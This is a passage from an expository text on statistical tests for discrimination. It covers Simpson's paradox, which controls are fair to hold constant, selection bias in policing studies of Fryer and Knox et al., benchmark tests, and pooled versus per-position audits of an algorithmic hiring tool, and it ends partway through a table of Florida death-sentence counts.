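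Some factors, such as age, can differ greatly between groups without being a product of unfair treatment. California's Department of Developmental Services funds support for more than 250,000 people with conditions such as autism, cerebral palsy and intellectual disability. An analysis showed that it spent about a third as much on the average Hispanic recipient as on the average white non-Hispanic one, which led to an allegation of discrimination. Stanley Taylor, a statistician the state consulted, found that the gap disappeared within age groups.

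Taylor and Mickel (2014) turned the case into a teaching exercise, *Simpson's Paradox: A Data Set and Discrimination Case Study Exercise*. They based its 1,000 records on the department's files but altered them to protect privacy, so the figures illustrate the case and are not the official ones:

| Age | Hispanic recipients | Average spending | White recipients | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
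| 0–5 | 44 | $1,393 | 20 | $1,367 |
| 6–12 | 91 | $2,312 | 46 | $2,052 |
| 13–17 | 103 | $3,955 | 67 | $3,904 |
| 18–21 | 78 | $9,960 | 69 | $10,133 |
| 22–50 | 43 | $40,924 | 133 | $40,188 |
| 51 and over | 17 | $55,585 | 66 | $52,670 |
| All | 376 | $11,066 | 401 | $24,698 |

Spending rises steeply with age because schools provide many services for children, while adults move out of their parents' homes and later lose their parents' help. Half of the white recipients were 22 or older, compared with 16% of the Hispanic recipients. If the Hispanic recipients had had the same age distribution as the white recipients, and the state had still spent what it actually did on Hispanic recipients at each age, their average would have been about $25,400, slightly above the white average.

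Age is a good factor to hold constant here because it affects how much support people need and the department can't affect it. A factor can therefore be strongly associated with ethnicity without being a product of unfair treatment. Even defenders of raw rates, who would want the department to explain the $13,600 gap, could accept age as the explanation.

State employees and students suggested that Hispanic families might rely more on relatives or know less about how to seek help. Taylor and Mickel acknowledge that both explanations are hard to model and could support an allegation of discrimination. If older Hispanic people were missing from the register because nobody had told them about the programme, the ages of those registered would partly reflect unequal access. The records also don't measure how severe each person's disability is, so equal spending at each age shows equal treatment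 only if needs were similar.

### Place of residence and COVID-19 deaths

Early in the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared each racial group's share of COVID-19 deaths with a weighted share of the population. It weighted every county by its share of the deaths:

```
weighted share of group g  =  sum over counties of

      (county's share of all deaths) × (g's share of county's population)
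```

A county with no deaths received no weight, and New York City, with a large share of the deaths, received a great deal. Cowger, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Weighted and Unweighted Population Data to Assess Inequities*, checked what this did to the official picture. They used the 54,861 deaths reported by 13 May 2020:

| Group | Share of deaths | Share of population | Weighted share | Deaths / population | Deaths / weighted share |
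|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 22.4% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 1.79 | 1.23 |
| White | 52.3% | 60.4% | 41.4% | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| Latinx | 16.6% | 18.3% | 26.8% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Asian | 5.8% | 5.7% | 11.5% | 1.02 | 0.50 |

White people made up a smaller share of the deaths than of the actual population, and black people made up a much larger share. Under the CDC's weighting, white people had the largest excess of deaths, at almost 11 percentage points. The CDC justified the weighting by pointing out that deaths were concentrated in places whose racial mix differed from the country's.

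Cowger and colleagues reply that the CDC treated geography as a nuisance to remove, although segregation is one of the main ways racism damages health. Policies such as redlining helped determine where black and Latinx people live and how crowded their housing is. The weighted figures show roughly what gap would remain if all groups lived in the same counties, so they poorly describe how much the epidemic harmed each group.

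Their objection is convincing for a national summary and for deciding where to send help. It is less convincing for finding out whether hospitals in the same area treated black and white patients differently, where the weighted comparison is closer to the right one. Segregation also explains only part of the geographic pattern. The virus reached New York early, partly because of international travel. Adjusting for county removes both the effects of segregation and the effects of where the virus happened to spread.

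Adjusting for age moves the comparison in the opposite direction. *Causal Confirmation Measures* uses CDC data up to July 2022 on the share of reported cases that ended in death. The rate was 1.04% for white people and 0.73% for everyone else, but white patients were older. If both groups had the same age distribution, the rates would be 0.80% for white people and 1.05% for everyone else. Age is a much safer control than county, although it is not entirely free of the effects of unfair treatment. If members of one group die younger from other causes, fewer of them reach the ages at which COVID-19 is most dangerous.

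Cowger and colleagues urged the CDC to drop the weighted figures and publish death rates by race, broken down by age, gender, education and ZIP code characteristics. The CDC's *Health Disparities* page shows both the weighted and unweighted distributions, so readers can at least see how much the adjustment matters.

### The personal rating at Harvard

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the disputed factor was a personal rating that Harvard's admissions staff gave each applicant for qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership. Asian American applicants had stronger academic records than white applicants on average but received lower personal ratings. Peter Arcidiacono, the plaintiffs' expert economist, left the rating out of his preferred model because he believed it was biased against Asian Americans. David Card, Harvard's expert economist, included it because he considered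 it a source of legitimate information.

Arcidiacono found a substantial penalty against Asian American applicants. In a later article based on the trial data, he and two colleagues estimated that Harvard would have admitted these applicants at a 19% higher rate without it. Card found no statistically significant effect of being Asian American, but his model showed a small negative effect when he left out the personal rating.

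The models also differed in ways other than the rating. Card included recruited athletes and the children of alumni, whom Arcidiacono excluded, analysed each year separately, and controlled for factors such as parents' occupations. Adding the personal rating to Arcidiacono's model removed less than half of the penalty, so the experts would have disagreed even if they had agreed about the rating.

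Some evidence suggested that the personal rating was biased. Alumni who interviewed applicants gave Asian Americans personal ratings similar to those of white applicants, while admissions staff, who usually had not met the applicants, rated Asian Americans lower. Harvard replied that its staff also read essays and recommendations. The district court found that teachers and counsellors had described Asian American applicants somewhat less favourably. It could not rule out bias in the personal ratings but did not find that Harvard had intentionally discriminated.

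The recommendations could have been biased, in which case Harvard's staff might have read them accurately and still passed on a disadvantage. Including the rating in the model is reasonable for testing whether staff penalised Asian Americans after rating them, but it is a mistake for testing whether the whole process did so if the ratings were part of the problem. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 because of how the university considered race, and did not need to settle which model was right.

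### Direct and systemic discrimination

The economists Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, offer a way to measure both kinds of harm. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of their group when their records are the same. Systemic discrimination means that unequal treatment elsewhere has changed those records. The total is the gap between people who had the same qualifications at a starting point that the researcher chooses:

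```
total     =  white people's average outcome − black people's average outcome

direct    =  average effect of changing only perceived race,
             given the records that white people have

systemic  =  what black people would gain from having white people's records
             while decision-makers still treated them as black

total     =  direct + systemic
```

The choice of what to hold constant can reverse a finding. In a 2024 draft of their paper, Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists who study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally often to black and white patients. A nurse takes each patient's history and passes a file to the doctor. The first economist gives black and white patients identical files and finds that doctors recommend screening slightly less often for white patients. The second has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds a slight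 bias against black patients, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients with the same actual cancer status and finds a large gap against black patients, who are less likely to know their family history because their relatives saw doctors less often.

All three are right about different parts of the process. The first takes the file as given, the second treats it as a possible product of unfair treatment, and the third extends this suspicion to the family history. Bohren and colleagues conclude that researchers must explicitly define "equally qualified".

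Their first experiment tested how discrimination can build up in hiring. They sent invented résumés to US automotive firms with names that suggested a black or a white applicant:

| Résumé | White name: called back | Black name: called back |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% |

Experience reduced the racial gap in callback rates from about 12 percentage points to four. But applicants need a first job to gain experience. Hiring managers told the researchers that about 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer. If every inexperienced applicant applied for eight jobs, the median number of local openings, and the outcomes were independent, about 70% of the white applicants and 45% of the black applicants would get a first job.

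When these people apply for their next job, employers call back 29.4% of the white applicants and 19.4% of the black applicants. If the black applicants had as much experience as the white ones, employers would call back 22.9% of them. On this rough calculation, 3.5 points of the ten-point gap are systemic and 6.5 are direct. As with Berkeley's departments, the split depends on which difference we remove first. If we equalize how employers treat the applicants before we equalize experience, only 1.4 points are systemic.

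In their own calculation, Bohren and colleagues attribute nearly half of the total to systemic discrimination at the median number of openings, so the exact share depends on the method. A standard experiment with experienced applicants would detect only the four-point gap. Systemic discrimination matters less when there are very few jobs, because hardly anyone gains experience, and when there are very many, because nearly everyone does.

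The second experiment concerned recommendation letters. The researchers gave a language model otherwise identical résumés with male and female names and had it write letters, which differed in ways that earlier studies had found in letters by people. For example, a letter for a man described him as "self-driven", while one for a woman called her "diligent". They then asked 296 hiring managers to assess candidates with three combinations of name and letter:

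- a man's name with a letter written for a man
- a woman's name with the same letter, after changing the name and pronouns
- a woman's name with a letter written for a woman

Managers rated the third set 0.29 standard deviations lower than the first on likelihood of hiring and 0.31 lower on expected wage. The first two sets differed little, so nearly all of the disadvantage came from the letters. An analyst who held the letters constant would have found no sex discrimination. The experiment shows that the wording can matter to people who hire, but not how often employers see such letters, since a model wrote them.

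Telling decision-makers that a factor reflects past discrimination may not be enough to close the gap. In an experiment from an earlier version of the paper, the researchers told hiring managers that previous discrimination had left black applicants with less work experience. The managers still favoured applicants with the records typical of white workers. They showed little direct discrimination, but most of the total gap remained.

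Bohren and colleagues distinguish two forms of systemic discrimination, and the distinction helps explain *Griggs*. Unfair treatment can make equally capable people look different on paper, as when unequal schooling denies a diploma to someone who could do the job well. It can also make people less productive, for example by denying them training. An employer can correct the first kind by ignoring or reinterpreting the record. Correcting the second may mean hiring people who will perform less well for a time, which is much more contested.

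Researchers can apply the same framework to existing records if they make stronger assumptions. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimates that black workers in its earnings data lose $3,740 a year to discrimination, of which $2,230 is direct and about $1,500 is systemic. Unlike in the experiments, race and background are not randomised, so the estimate depends on the assumption that differences in education and employment result from unequal access.

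### Allowable covariates in health research

Before they calculate a gap, health researchers often decide which factors are tainted by unfair treatment. In 2003 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, defined racial disparities in care to exclude differences that arise because patients have different clinical needs or prefer different treatments. Researchers who apply this definition usually adjust for health but not for income or education.

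Suppose that 60% of white patients with a heart condition have an operation, compared with 40% of black patients. Five points of this 20-point gap come from differences in clinical need and eight from differences in income. A study that adjusts for both reports a disparity of seven points. One that adjusts only for need reports 15, because it counts the eight points from income as part of the disparity, on the grounds that poverty is not a medical reason to go without an operation.

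The epidemiologist John Jackson calls the factors that an analyst may fairly adjust for "allowable" covariates. In 2021, he separated the ethical choice of these covariates from the statistical need to control for confounding. Suppose researchers want to know how much a racial gap in blood pressure would shrink if doctors prescribed treatment equally. Income may affect both who gets treatment and who recovers, so the researchers need to adjust for it when they estimate the treatment's effect. But they can still include the part of the gap that comes from income in the gap they report.

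An analyst can accept that estimating an effect requires controlling for income without accepting that income excuses a disparity. Disputes over controls often confuse these two claims. Even the standard examples of allowable factors are open to challenge. Patient preference is one, but patients may decline an operation because doctors have treated them badly before, and their preference is then itself a product of unfair treatment.

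### What the law accepts

*Griggs* made business necessity the test for a requirement that excludes one group more than another. Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991, and the employer has to prove that a practice with a disparate impact meets it. The law therefore does not require a full history of every factor. A requirement that reflects past unfair treatment can be lawful if it is necessary for the job, while one that disproportionately excludes a group for no good reason can be unlawful whatever its origin.

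The test has been hard to use. Selmi's (2006) review of court decisions found that disparate-impact claims had rarely succeeded except against written employment tests. The America First Policy Institute's *Equal Treatment & College Degree Barriers* objects to the theory itself, arguing that it labels equal treatment as discrimination. It adds that the law restricts aptitude tests and high-school diplomas but puts no comparable limits on college-degree requirements, and that this distorts the labour and education markets. If courts do apply the rule unevenly, that is also a reason to examine degree requirements more closely.

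President Trump adopted the critics' position in Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact, and its plan to withdraw its 1978 guidelines continues the same policy. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The 1991 statute remains in force, so workers themselves can still bring disparate-impact claims against employers.

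The European Union has moved the other way on pay. Its Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 requires larger employers to report the gap between men's and women's average pay in each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if three conditions are met:

- the gap in a category is at least 5%
- the employer has not justified it by objective, gender-neutral criteria
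- the employer has not corrected it within six months of reporting

The directive compares people within categories but requires employers to justify any further adjustment. It also prohibits employers from undervaluing relevant soft skills, since job grading can itself be unfair. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the Dutch government had already announced that it would miss the deadline. The first reports are due in June 2027, so as of late 2026 the 5% test has no results yet.

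### Evidence that a factor is tainted

A factor's correlation with race or sex is only a reason to look further, as the Californian data show. The most direct evidence of unfairness is unequal treatment at the stage that produced the factor. For work experience, this evidence comes from Bohren and colleagues' résumé experiment, in which employers called back inexperienced applicants with black names half as often as identical applicants with white names. For the diploma that Duke Power required, the evidence was the history of segregated schools.

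When an experiment is impossible, an analyst can check whether discrimination affected the factor by treating it as an outcome. For academic rank, the analyst could compare how long men and women with similar publications and teaching records waited for promotion. A gap would suggest that discrimination affected rank, while a well-measured comparison that found no gap would support including rank in the pay analysis. But this comparison also needs controls, and discrimination may have influenced one of them, publications.

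A second measure of the same quality can also help. At Harvard, the alumni's ratings provided a check on the staff's, although the two groups had seen different evidence. The outcome test can also be applied to the factor itself, by comparing how men and women with the same rank or rating later perform. Infra-marginality is a problem here too, so the result can suggest unfair treatment but not prove it.

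How far back to look for unfair treatment depends on what the analyst wants to establish. A university controls its own promotions, so a study of its conduct should check whether they were fair before holding rank constant. Evidence of bias in the schools its staff attended, which it does not control, would not by itself show that the university had treated anyone unfairly. That evidence becomes relevant to the university's conduct when the university rewards a qualification that the work does not require.

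## Were the records already filtered by the decisions under test?

Unfair treatment can also determine who appears in the data. Police files cover only people officers stopped, and prosecutors' files cover only people officers arrested. Analysing such a file holds the earlier decision constant, because everyone in it was stopped or arrested. If that decision was biased, comparing how groups were treated afterwards can hide the bias or make the group treated worse appear to be treated better. Most of the debate about this problem concerns the use of force by US police.

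### How stops can hide a gap in force

Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 black people in the same circumstances. In each group, 100 people are doing something serious, such as fighting, and 200 are doing something minor, such as loitering. Officers stop everyone doing something serious, but only the black people doing something minor.

| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by officers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
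| Serious cases: force / stops | 40 / 100 | 50 / 100 |
| Minor cases: force / stops | 0 / 0 | 40 / 200 |
| All cases: force / stops | 40 / 100 | 90 / 300 |
| Force per person stopped | 40% | 30% |
| Force per person seen | 4% | 9% |

Officers use force against more than twice as many black people as white people. Yet among the people they stop, the rate of force is ten percentage points higher for white people. If officers had stopped only 50 black people in minor cases and used force against ten of them, the records would have shown a rate of 40% for both groups.

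The comparison misleads because all the white people in the records were involved in something serious, while two-thirds of the black people were not. An analyst who knew which cases were serious could compare only those and find a ten-point gap against black people. But officers also react to things they rarely record on their forms, such as how threatening someone seemed.

```
race    →  stop  →  force
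race    →  force
threat  →  stop
threat  →  force
```

The stop is a mediator, because race affects whom officers stop and a stop can lead to force. It is also a collider, a factor that two others influence, because apparent threat affects whom officers stop too. Looking only at stops therefore causes two errors. It leaves out force that black people experience only because officers stopped them, and it makes the white people in the comparison more threatening on average than the black people.

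### Fryer's findings

The best-known study of the subject is the economist Roland Fryer's *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2016), which analysed about five million stops of pedestrians in New York between 2003 and 2013. Officers used some force, from laying hands on a person to striking with a baton, in 15.3% of stops of white people. The odds of force were about 53% higher for black people and nearly that much higher for Hispanic people. After Fryer adjusted for the circumstances of the stop, the person's behaviour, the precinct and the year, the odds were still 18% higher for black people and 12% higher for Hispanic people. In a national survey of the public, the adjusted gaps were larger.

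The result for shootings was different. Fryer's team read Houston police reports and compared shootings by officers with a sample of arrests in which lethal force might have been justified, for offences such as resisting arrest or attacking an officer. In the raw figures, officers were 24% less likely to shoot at black people than at people who were neither black nor Hispanic. With a full set of controls, the estimated gap was 27%, but it was imprecise and not statistically significant. Fryer concluded that he had found no evidence of racial discrimination in shootings. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the final version in 2019.

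In a blog post on the working paper, Sethi (2016) described the two pools of records behind the Houston result, one of arrests and one of shootings. The arrest records may already reflect bias, because officers decide whom to arrest for resisting or evading them. Suppose officers arrest 500 black and 500 white people on such charges and shoot at ten in each group, a rate of 2%. If they would not have arrested 100 of the black people had those people been white, and shot at none of those 100, the rate among the other 400 black people is 2.5%, a gap that the equal overall rates conceal.

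Fryer recognised the problem and presented the results as conditional on an encounter with police. As a partial check, he compared the racial gap in shootings across the types of call that brought officers to the scene. The gap did not differ significantly, which he took as evidence that officers were not distorting the sample by seeking out confrontations in the street. This evidence is indirect because officers can use discretion about arrests on any type of call.

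Durlauf and Heckman (2020) criticised the study in a comment in the same journal, and Fryer (2020) responded. According to *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, a paper by three political scientists who also criticised Fryer, Durlauf and Heckman called analysing only encounters that involved detention "a classic route to selection bias".

### Knox, Lowe and Mummolo's correction

In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) had already worked out how large the error is. They ask how often officers would have used force against the black people they stopped if those people had been white. Officers would not have stopped some of them, and so would not have used force against them. Officers would have used force against the others at the same rate as against the white people they stopped.

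```
B  =  force rate among black people stopped
W  =  force rate among white people stopped
ρ  =  share of black people stopped whom officers would not
      have stopped if they had been white

rate if they had been white  =  (1 − ρ) × W  +  ρ × 0

effect of race               =  B − (1 − ρ) × W
                             =  (B − W) + ρ × W
```

The usual comparison gives only B − W, which is too low whenever officers stop some black people because of their race and use any force against white people. In the example above, B − W is −10 percentage points. But ρ is two-thirds and W is 40%, so the effect is about +17 points, or 50 of the 90 uses of force against black people. Controls that make the groups comparable when officers first see them do not remove the error, since the example already assumes identical circumstances.

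The records give only a range for the average effect across everyone officers stopped, black and white, because an analyst who knows ρ still cannot tell how much of the force against black people occurred in stops that officers would have made anyway. In the example, the range is 10 to 25 points, and the true figure is 15.

Knox and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The records include every use of force.
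- Officers never stop a white person whom they would have let pass if black.
- Force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make regardless of race as in those they make because of it.
- After adjustment for recorded factors, officers encounter both groups in similar circumstances.

The last assumption is the most demanding, and testing it requires data on people whom officers saw but did not stop. Knox and colleagues point out that earlier studies relied on it too. The second assumption might not hold when officers suspect a white person of visiting a black neighbourhood to buy drugs, but leaving out stops for suspected drug deals produced similar results.

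To apply the correction to New York, they took ρ from earlier research. A 2007 study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss implied that about 32% of stops of black people were discriminatory. A 2016 study by Goel, Rao and Shroff found evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8% of stops of white people and 2.5% of comparable stops of black people. Race-based stops would have to make up 34% of stops of black people to lower the rate that far if they never produced such evidence, and more if they sometimes did.

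| New York, 2003–2013 | Usual method | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, black people | 3.9 | at least 15.5 |
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Hispanic people | 0.4 | at least 13.0 |
| Uses of force against black and Hispanic people because of race | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Share of all force against these groups | 10% | 39% |

Most of the increase comes from the stops themselves. Officers used force in about 15% of stops of white people. If a third of the stops of black and Hispanic people would not have happened had the person been white, force at that same rate in those stops adds about five uses of force per 100 stops. Across roughly four million stops of black and Hispanic people, that is about 200,000 of the 232,000 additional incidents. The corrected figures therefore mainly reflect force in stops that officers would not have made if the person had been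 white. They do not show that officers were four times as biased once a stop had begun.

Knox and colleagues also found a problem in Fryer's analysis of more severe force. At each level of severity, Fryer had dropped the stops in which officers used only milder force. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8% of all uses of force from the data. Fryer's finding that the racial gap stays about the same as force becomes more severe relied on this procedure, though his figures for any use of force did not.

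Their own paper has needed two corrections. An *Erratum* corrected a sentence that said the effect of race was at least 26 more Hispanic people pushed against a wall per 1,000 stops; the lower limit in the paper's table is 22. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), they reported that a coding error had set ρ at 0.35 instead of 0.32 in the table's estimates for black people. Using the intended value changes the figures slightly but not the conclusions.

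The recalculation covers non-lethal force in New York. The same argument gives reason to doubt Fryer's finding on shootings in Houston. But Knox and colleagues did not estimate how biased the Houston arrests were, so they have not shown that a corrected analysis would find discrimination.

### The effect of race at the second decision

Even when the first decision was biased, the second can sometimes be tested fairly. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to bring charges. The officer's perception of the suspect's race may have influenced the arrest, but the prosecutor's could not have, because it came later. We can therefore ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the race stated in the report had been changed after the arrest.

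Arrest records alone are enough to estimate this effect if two conditions hold. The first, subset ignorability, is that among arrested people with the same recorded details, perceived race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either description. In practice, the analyst needs nearly all the relevant information the prosecutor saw. The second, overlap, is that the records include both black and white people with each set of details. The calculation is then the same standardisation as for Berkeley, with recorded details replacing departments and everyone arrested serving as the common mix.

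Gaebler and colleagues tested the method in simulations in which both the officers and the prosecutor discriminated. The estimates matched the true bias in charging when the controls included the arrest report, however biased the arrests were, and understated it when the report was left out. The simulated officers also wrote biased reports, but this did not invalidate the estimates, which were meant to isolate how the prosecutor used those reports. A prosecutor who treats identical reports identically therefore passes this test even if officers exaggerate what black suspects did.

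In the invented stops, this effect is much narrower than the one Knox and colleagues measure. Suppose that officers, if required to stop white people in minor cases, would have used force against 15% of them, compared with 20% of black people. Race as perceived after the stop would then explain 20 of the 90 uses of force against black people, ten in serious cases and ten in minor ones. Knox and colleagues' measure attributes 50 to race because it also includes 30 that would not have happened without the stop. The records contain no white people in minor cases, so overlap fails and the 15% figure could not be estimated from them.

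The two groups partly disagree about which assumptions a study needs. Knox and colleagues argue that estimating the narrower effect requires force to be equally common in both kinds of stops after adjusting for recorded factors. Gaebler and colleagues prove that subset ignorability and overlap are enough, and that an analyst need not know what led to the first decision. But the practical difficulty is similar, because subset ignorability is unlikely to hold if an officer's unrecorded sense of threat influences both the stop and the force. Gaebler and colleagues say that use of force is a hard case, because the same officer makes both decisions and it is difficult to imagine changing the person's race partway through. Their defence of the method is therefore much stronger for prosecutors' decisions than for police use of force, which Fryer studied.

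They applied it to felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the black people arrested and 50% of the white people. After adjustment for criminal history, alleged offences and other details, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for black people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Men were 2.5 points more likely to be charged than similar women. The records left out some information that prosecutors used, such as forensic evidence. An omitted factor as informative as criminal history would not have changed the direction of either result, but one as informative as the alleged offence could have reversed the result for race.

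Equal charging rates can still burden one group heavily. Prosecutors in this county charged black and white people arrested for drug possession at nearly the same rate, yet 62% of those they charged were black, a far higher share than among the county's residents. Gaebler and colleagues say that such decisions have an unjustified disparate impact if prosecuting drug crimes does not serve the community's goals.

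They also question whether any starting point is neutral. Knox and colleagues start their analysis when an officer sees someone, which leaves out the decision to patrol that neighbourhood. An analysis could instead start with that decision, or earlier. The starting point determines which part of the process is examined for discrimination, so researchers should state which part their study covers.

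### Benchmarks for the first decision

Correcting the New York figures requires an estimate of how biased the stops were. Researchers often use a benchmark test, which compares the people officers stopped with some measure of the people they might have stopped. Fryer calculated black people's representation in New York stops relative to several benchmarks and divided it by the same measure for white people. A value above 1 suggests bias against black people.

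| Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|
| Men aged 18 to 34 | 4.23 |
| People arrested for a range of felonies and misdemeanours | 1.43 |
| People arrested for felonies | 1.03 |
| People arrested for robbery | 0.55 |

Depending on the benchmark, the same stops suggest severe bias against black people, hardly any, or bias in their favour. The 32% estimate that Knox and colleagues used also relies on a benchmark, the previous year's arrests. They regard the estimate as conservative because earlier arrests may reflect discrimination. But someone who thought robbery arrests were the right comparison could set ρ to zero, which would remove the correction. The estimate based on evidence found during stops avoids this dispute but depends on the outcome chosen. Fryer found that stops of black people were less likely than stops of white people to turn up weapons or contraband, but more likely to end in arrest.

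*The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police* (Weinberger 2023) discusses an example from Neil and Winship's 2019 review of such tests. In a population of 100,000 black and 100,000 white people, 15,000 black people and 10,000 white people commit crimes. Police stop 10,000 black people and 5,000 white people. Relative to the number of offenders, they stop black people 1.33 times as often, which looks like discrimination. But suppose police stop people only in public places, which 40,000 black people and 20,000 white people use. Stopping a quarter of the people there, regardless of race, would produce the same figures.

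Neil and Winship conclude that the benchmark used the wrong denominator. Weinberger replies that no statistical rule can identify the right one. If race is correlated with the use of public places but does not affect it, an analyst should hold that use constant. If housing discrimination pushed black families into neighbourhoods where people spend more time outdoors, the use of public places is a mediator. Whether to hold it constant then depends on whether the complaint is only about how officers treat people in public or also about the decision to concentrate stops there.

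Weinberger draws the stronger conclusion that a benchmark figure alone is not evidence for or against discrimination, because another split of the data might remove or reverse the gap. An analyst who changes her mind after such a split has learned that the first figure never justified her conclusion, not that new evidence outweighs the old.

Under the US Supreme Court's 1996 *Armstrong* decision, defendants who allege discrimination can obtain fuller disclosure only if they first have evidence that the authorities treated similar people of another race differently. They often cannot show who counts as similar, because police do not have to reveal how they choose whom to stop. Siegler and Admussen propose granting disclosure when police target people of colour at a rate above their share of the population. Weinberger also wants to lower this requirement, but would let defendants support their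 claim with a causal model. Prosecutors could then accept that model or answer with their own, which would have to reveal some of the criteria police use.

Weinberger is right that the figure needs further assumptions, but people seldom interpret such figures without background knowledge. A judge who knows that black and white drivers use the same road in similar numbers and drive in similar ways can reasonably treat a large gap in stops as evidence. Weinberger's proposal would require the judge to state those assumptions so that the other side could challenge them.

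### Data that could settle a case

The most useful missing figures are the numbers of black and white people whom officers saw, including those they did not stop. Under their four assumptions, Knox and colleagues show that these two totals are enough to calculate the effect of race per encounter. For the invented stops, the calculation is:

```
black people:   30% of those stopped  ×  30% stop rate  =  9%
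white people:   40% of those stopped  ×  10% stop rate  =  4%

effect of race per encounter  =  5 percentage points
```

Knox and colleagues propose using speed cameras to take a random sample of passing cars. Researchers would then match the number plates to registration and police records to find out which drivers officers stopped, fined, searched or used force against. Cameras also capture much of what officers can see before a stop, including speed and the car's condition. This method would cover traffic stops but not most encounters on foot. It also would not isolate how officers treated drivers after stopping them, because the data would still not include the officers' suspicions. Knox and Mummolo (2025) returned to missing police data in *New Data Fill Long-Standing Gaps in the Study of Policing*, published in *Science*.

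Some existing records come from encounters that officers did not choose. Knox and colleagues cite a 2018 study by West of police responses to traffic accidents, where the race of the responding officer is arguably random. They also cite comparisons of traffic stops made before dark with stops made after dark, when a driver's race is harder for officers to see.

Randomised audits avoid this problem when researchers can run them. Robertson and colleagues gave prosecutors invented case files that differed in the suspect's race and found no racial bias in charging. The researchers wrote the files, so earlier arrest decisions could not distort the comparison, but the prosecutors knew that no real defendant was involved. For police stops, Fryer describes an ideal experiment in which similar people of different races behave identically near the same patrolling officers. This could measure bias in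 whom officers approach, but researchers could not ethically extend it to the use of force.

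## At what level should decisions be pooled?

Hiring figures can cover one job, every job at a company, or every company that uses the same software. Pooling many decisions can hide unequal treatment in some of them, but splitting them up can leave so few people in each comparison that chance determines the result.

### One vendor, 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company pymetrics screened these applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants whose play resembled the employees'.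 Positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, so the paper counts applicants who weren't recommended as rejected.

They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant:

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to the white rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests |
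|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |

The pooled rates pass the four-fifths rule easily, as researchers at pymetrics had reported. But 82 individual positions had an adverse impact on black applicants even after the correction. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from black people, and 30.7% of black applicants applied to at least one of them.

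The ratio of 0.90 compares two pooled rates. Bommasani and colleagues also report 0.839, an average of the ratios in separate positions. It is lower partly because it compares black applicants with whichever group did best in each position. White applicants average 0.962 on the same measure because they did not always do best.

Pooling masks how uneven the gap is, but this is not a strict Simpson's reversal, because black applicants have a lower rate than white applicants in the pooled figures and the split figures do not show them ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns could cancel out in the average, but the tool would still rarely recommend black applicants for finance jobs.

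If the 82 positions had recommended black applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications from black people there would have succeeded, or 29 in every 100. That would have raised the success rate across all applications from black people by 7.4 percentage points, more than the pooled gap of 5.8 points between black and white applicants. So black applicants must have done comparatively well at other positions or applied more often to positions that recommended most people.

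Grouping positions by occupation hid nearly as much disparity as pooling all of them. Among the occupational groups that Bommasani and colleagues list, only architecture and engineering had average ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Each of those averages covers at most ten positions.

Pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from every model before clients used it. Outside researchers funded by the company examined seven models and confirmed that it had constrained them to limit adverse impact. A model that passes such a check during development can still produce unequal results among later applicants.

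About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions and people as a result, since they could not test positions where too few applicants reported it. However, the measured gaps could be too large or too small if people who report their race differ from those who don't. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and they do not know whom employers hired. Their results therefore establish unequal recommendation rates, but not that the models were unlawful or rejected better candidates.

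### Death sentences in Florida

Pooled rates can also point in the wrong direction. The sociologist Michael Radelet published a study in 1981 of killings between strangers in 20 Florida counties. Statistics LibreTexts, an open textbook, reproduces the counts. Radelet and Glenn Pierce later studied the whole state over 12 years, as they report in *Choosing Those Who Will Die* (Radelet and Pierce, 1991). The table gives the number of death sentences and the number of cases:

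| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **20 counties, 1976–77** | | |
| White victim | 19 / 151 (12.6%) | 11 / 63 (17.5%) |
| Black victim | 0 / 9 (0%) | 6 / 103 (5.8%) |
| All | 19 / 160 (11.9%) | 17 / 166 (10.2%) |
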